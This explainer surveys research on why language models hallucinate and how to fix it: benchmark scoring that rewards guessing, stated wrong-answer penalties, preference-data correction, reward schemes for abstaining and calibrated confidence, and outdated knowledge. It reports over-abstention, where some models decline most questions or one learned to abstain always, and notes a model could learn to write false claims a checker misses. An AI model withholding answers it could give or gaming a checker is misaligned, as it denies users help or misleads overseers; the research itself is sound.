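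Kalai and colleagues prove that when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, abstaining is never the best choice, because whatever a model's beliefs about the right answer, at least one answer has some chance of being right. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only WildBench, which uses real user chats, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points out of 10 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with some invented details would get 5 or 6.

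Such scores affect training because developers use them to choose data, methods and models. In its preprint, OpenAI imagines model A, which declines to answer whenever it is unsure, and model B, which is identical except that it always guesses. B would score higher on nearly every popular test, so a developer who chooses by score would keep B.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and abstaining earns 0. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points from answering. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the penalty therefore has to be

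*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a confidence threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the preprint's figure of 2 is a misprint) and 9 for 90%. AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1. A test can create the same incentive without penalties by giving 0 points for a wrong answer and *t* points for an abstention, where *t* is the threshold written as a fraction.

OpenAI's explainer compares GPT-5-mini with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Applying penalties to these results gives the following scores per 100 questions.

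| Penalty | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

Once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points, o4-mini loses its lead. With a penalty of 1 point, a program that always answers "I don't know" scores higher than both models. This comparison is slightly unfair to the models, which had no information about a penalty and might have abstained more with it.

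### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question, which they call an *open rubric*. They first tried this on the same two models, with an instruction to always give a best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while o4-mini's went from 20.6% to 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini moved ahead. GPT-5-mini had previously declined 63% of the questions and now answered nearly all of those. Only roughly one in eleven of the extra guesses was right, so it had been declining mostly questions it could not answer.

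The main experiment tested four leading models of the time on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a simple remedy for hallucination. With the remedy, the model answered each question twice, then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Each arrow in the table goes from the model's result without the remedy to its result with it. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

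| Model | Correct, rule not stated | Wrong, rule not stated | Score per question, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three models and a third from the fourth. But it also lowered accuracy in all four, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved scores at every penalty above zero. Scores also improved when the penalty was zero, but there Kalai and colleagues used a different remedy, in which the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

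Stating the rule also helped without the check. Under a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty increased, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the check scored below zero, which is worse than always abstaining. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

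Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. The harm an error does also depends on the question, and they contrast an invented acronym with a wrong weight limit for a lift. A model that follows stated rules perfectly would still have to estimate the stakes in ordinary use.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Moon tested the proposal on twelve versions of four small open models. If a model follows the rule, it should abstain more often as the threshold rises. Moon also tested adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows how often, on average, the models abstained on 500 trivia questions.

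| Prompt | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The line raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect on abstention with the line, and slightly reduced it without the line. Models also sometimes declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which contradicts the rule. This happened on up to 40% of questions in one version.

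In another test, Moon showed the models one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked them whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04, so not knowing how likely they are to be right doesn't fully explain their behaviour. However, some of the models relied partly on their own estimate instead of the stated probability, so the test doesn't fully isolate their ability to apply a rule.

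The largest model Moon tried had only 32 billion parameters, and the tests on it were less detailed. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to the threshold. But Moon also cites a result in which GPT-4o, a much larger model than Moon's, abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% confident. So a rise in abstention does not by itself show that a model is weighing its confidence against the stated penalty.

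Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model in a separate chat whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability, and released only answers whose probability was above the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. A higher threshold guarantees fewer answers but not better scores. When Moon set up the conversion on one collection of questions and used it on another with more obscure facts, the system did worse at 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining.

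In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a single prompt that asked the model to state its confidence, told it how answers would be scored, and gave it five principles to follow, such as "Always tell the truth". A correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.4, so answering was worthwhile only above 70% confidence. Whenever the model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a correct answer.

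On questions about little-known facts, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of the time, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% of the time, and 36% of its answers were wrong. It withheld 64% of its errors while giving 81% of its correct answers. However, it was right on 64% of the questions it answered, whereas a model that estimated its confidence well and followed the payoffs would have been right on more than 70%.

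The model's responses to more extreme scoring rules suggest that it did not calculate their consequences. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have raised its confidence threshold for answering from 70% to over 99%, but the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. When abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer only 1, it should never have answered, yet it still gave 68% of its correct answers. A prompt like this can make a model more cautious, but developers have to measure by how much.

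### Correcting preference data

Training can change a model's behaviour without relying on the user's prompt. F-DPO, a method from Chaduvula and colleagues, starts with ordinary preference data. GPT-4o-mini labels both answers to each prompt as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the other is factual, F-DPO swaps them so that the factual answer becomes the preferred one. The model would then be trained to prefer Ruth Adeyemi even if a rater chose Daniel Croft over her in 2025.

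F-DPO also increases the weight of pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer. Let *m* be how far training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the other. Standard DPO minimises −log σ(β*m*), where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. As *m* grows, this loss shrinks and the pair changes the model less. For these pairs, F-DPO replaces *m* with *m* − λ, with λ set to 100 in the main tests, so they keep changing the model for much longer. This change produced most of the benefit. In one model, Qwen3-8B, swapping alone lowered the hallucination rate from 30% to 28%, the extra weight alone lowered it to 15%, and both together lowered it to 8%.

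Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Compared with the starting models, standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five, while F-DPO lowered it in six. With F-DPO, the rate fell from 42% to 8% in Qwen3-8B and rose only in the small Gemma-2-2B, from 9.8% to 11.6%.

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini grades well. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, where scores don't depend on that grader, the largest model improved from 50% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with standard DPO. This is good evidence that F-DPO does more than raise GPT-4o-mini's grades, at least for common misconceptions.

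Chaduvula and colleagues describe FLAME, a 2024 method that trains models in several stages, with separate rewards for factuality and for following instructions. Ye and colleagues train models to summarise documents, using pairs of summaries that differ in only a few words. They keep a pair only if two imperfect automatic checkers agree on which summary is more faithful to the document. Both summaries have nearly the same style, so the model has little to learn from the pair except the factual difference.

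### Rewarding single claims

For long answers, a developer can also reward each claim that a checker supports and penalise each it rejects. If the checker is perfect, the penalty formula applies to each claim separately, so with a penalty of 1, a claim is worth including if it has more than a 50% chance of being true.

Real checkers make mistakes, which weakens this incentive. Suppose a checker catches 52% of false claims and wrongly rejects 11% of true ones, the rates that Wang and colleagues measured for sentences. If each approval adds 1 point and each rejection subtracts 1, a true claim gains 0.78 points on average and a false one loses only 0.04. Including a claim then raises the expected score whenever the claim has more than about a 5% chance of being true. The penalty for a rejection would have to be about 2.2 points to bring that threshold back to 50%. Even that would help only if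 the checker's mistakes were random. Training rewards whatever the checker approves, so a model could learn to write the kinds of false claim that the checker tends to miss.

The reward can also make answers vague. Suppose a model is 60% sure that Adeyemi became director in 2021 and 95% sure that it happened in the 2020s. If a perfect checker adds 1 point for a true answer and subtracts 1 for a false one, giving the exact year earns 0.2 points on average and giving the decade earns 0.9. If the reward is instead the share of claims that are supported, the model does best by giving only its safest claim. Developers therefore need to reward useful detail as well, but rewarding the number of supported claims too strongly encourages padding.

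### Rewarding abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model writes several responses to each question, and the algorithm makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Abstaining scores above the average when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, so training favours it when the model's answers would be right less than half of the time.

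Ordinary training for accuracy uses only two rewards, 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. If a group of responses contains only wrong answers and abstentions, all the rewards are equal, so training does not favour abstaining. If the group also contains a correct answer, training makes abstentions less likely. In the experiment, abstention soon fell almost to zero.

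The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B answering from memory, averaged over four question sets. R-Tuning, the comparison method, fine-tunes the model to answer "I don't know" to every question it got wrong in all 256 attempts. The last column is what remains after the other two.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
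| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL and R-Tuning abstained about equally often, but TruthRL gave many more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. R-Tuning also worked poorly on new subjects. On one set of school mathematics problems, it declined to answer 91%, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 2%. TruthRL declined 3% and scored slightly higher than the original model.

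Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, this time giving the model retrieved documents. If abstaining earns a reward of *a*, answering has a higher expected reward only when the model's confidence is above (1 + *a*)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
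| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Changing the payoffs in training moved abstention in the right direction, while stating them in the prompt hardly did so in Moon's models. But training this way produces a separate model for each threshold. Moon tried to train one model to follow any threshold stated in the prompt, and it answered fewer questions at 0.3, a threshold it had not been trained on, than at the stricter 0.5. Its learned caution also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. At 0.75 it answered only 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to over 90%.

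### Rewarding honest confidence

A model could instead always answer and state how sure it is, leaving the threshold to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward in their method, RLCR, is

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and the same answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

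If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states that probability as *q*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*². This is highest when *q* equals *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model maximises it by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

Other ways of scoring confidence can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. A logarithmic score, like the Brier score, rewards honest confidence. But if it replaces the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

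Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with several paragraphs of text, sometimes with the relevant paragraphs removed. The model answered 63.0% of questions correctly after training for accuracy alone and 62.1% after RLCR. To measure calibration, they grouped answers with similar stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 37 percentage points after training for accuracy alone and 3 points after RLCR. A model that was right 63% of the time and always claimed to be certain would have a gap of about 37 points.

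On six other question sets, the gap was 40 points before training, 46 after training for accuracy and 21 after RLCR. RLCR therefore also helped on new material, but a model that is off by 21 points on average still needs checking before anyone relies on its percentages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes RLCR as an incentive for calibration that guarantees nothing about a deployed model. A newer method, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses the confidence a model expresses while it reasons as well as its confidence in the final answer.

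Good calibration also doesn't prevent false statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its answers could still mislead a reader who ignores the confidence figure or copies the answer without it.

### The cost of abstaining too often

KGHaluBench tests models on three facts about a randomly chosen person or thing. Robertson and colleagues found that GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, GPT-5-mini 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 49%. They call this over-abstention, but they did not ask for a best guess, so they could not measure how many correct answers the models had withheld. The larger GPT-5, which knows more and so has less need to abstain, declined only 10%. When it did answer, it described the wrong subject about as often as GPT-5-mini did.

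Zong and colleagues used follow-up guesses to measure directly how many correct answers are lost. When they simply told GPT-5 mini to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions under the same instruction. A model that answers so rarely makes very few false statements, but it is not useful. Moon also cites work in which reinforcement learning with an option to abstain produced a model that always abstained.

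Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers penalised refusals more than factual errors, so a developer that adds a reward for truthfulness but keeps training on such ratings rewards opposite behaviours. Even if its model abstains only when it should, the developer could lose users to a competitor whose model always answers. Robertson and colleagues suggest that a model that declines to answer should tell the user where to find reliable information.

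### Outdated knowledge held with confidence

All these methods depend on the model being more confident in some answers than in others. In the earlier example, the model still gives a 95% chance in October that Ruth Adeyemi runs the Fenmark Trust, when the true chance is about 82%. With a penalty of 9, the expected score for naming her is a gain of 0.5 points using the model's estimate, but a loss of 0.8 using the true chance. The penalty does not make the model abstain, because its confidence is out of date too.

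If directors change at a rate of 20% a year, a model that lowered its confidence over time would be less than 90% confident in Adeyemi about three months after the cutoff and less than 75% confident after about fourteen months. The training methods could teach this only if they included questions whose answers had changed since the model's cutoff, with a current answer key. Elbadry and colleagues' probe suggests that models contain some information about which facts are likely to have changed, which such training may be able to use.

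The training would also need to vary the date in the prompt. Otherwise, the model would learn the right confidence for the month of its training and become overconfident again as time passed. The main results for TruthRL and RLCR do not separate outdated answers from other errors, so they can't show whether either method helps with outdated answers. Chaduvula and colleagues say their definition of hallucination does not explicitly cover whether a fact is still current.

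These methods can make a model less accurate if the labels are outdated. If a judge with a January cutoff labels the answer "Jonas Weil" as hallucinated, F-DPO would reverse a rater's correct preference for that answer and give the pair extra weight. TruthRL's reward would penalise a model for naming him if the answer key dated from February.

Without web access, a model's best answer is that Adeyemi was the director in January and that this may have changed. That is more useful than "I don't know", but a test that accepts only "Jonas Weil" would probably mark it wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that their three categories of correct, wrong and abstaining are deliberately simple and would need extending to cover hedged answers such as "I would guess". Scoring also needs to cover dated answers. If they score no higher than answers that present the old name as current, a model has little incentive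 to give the date.
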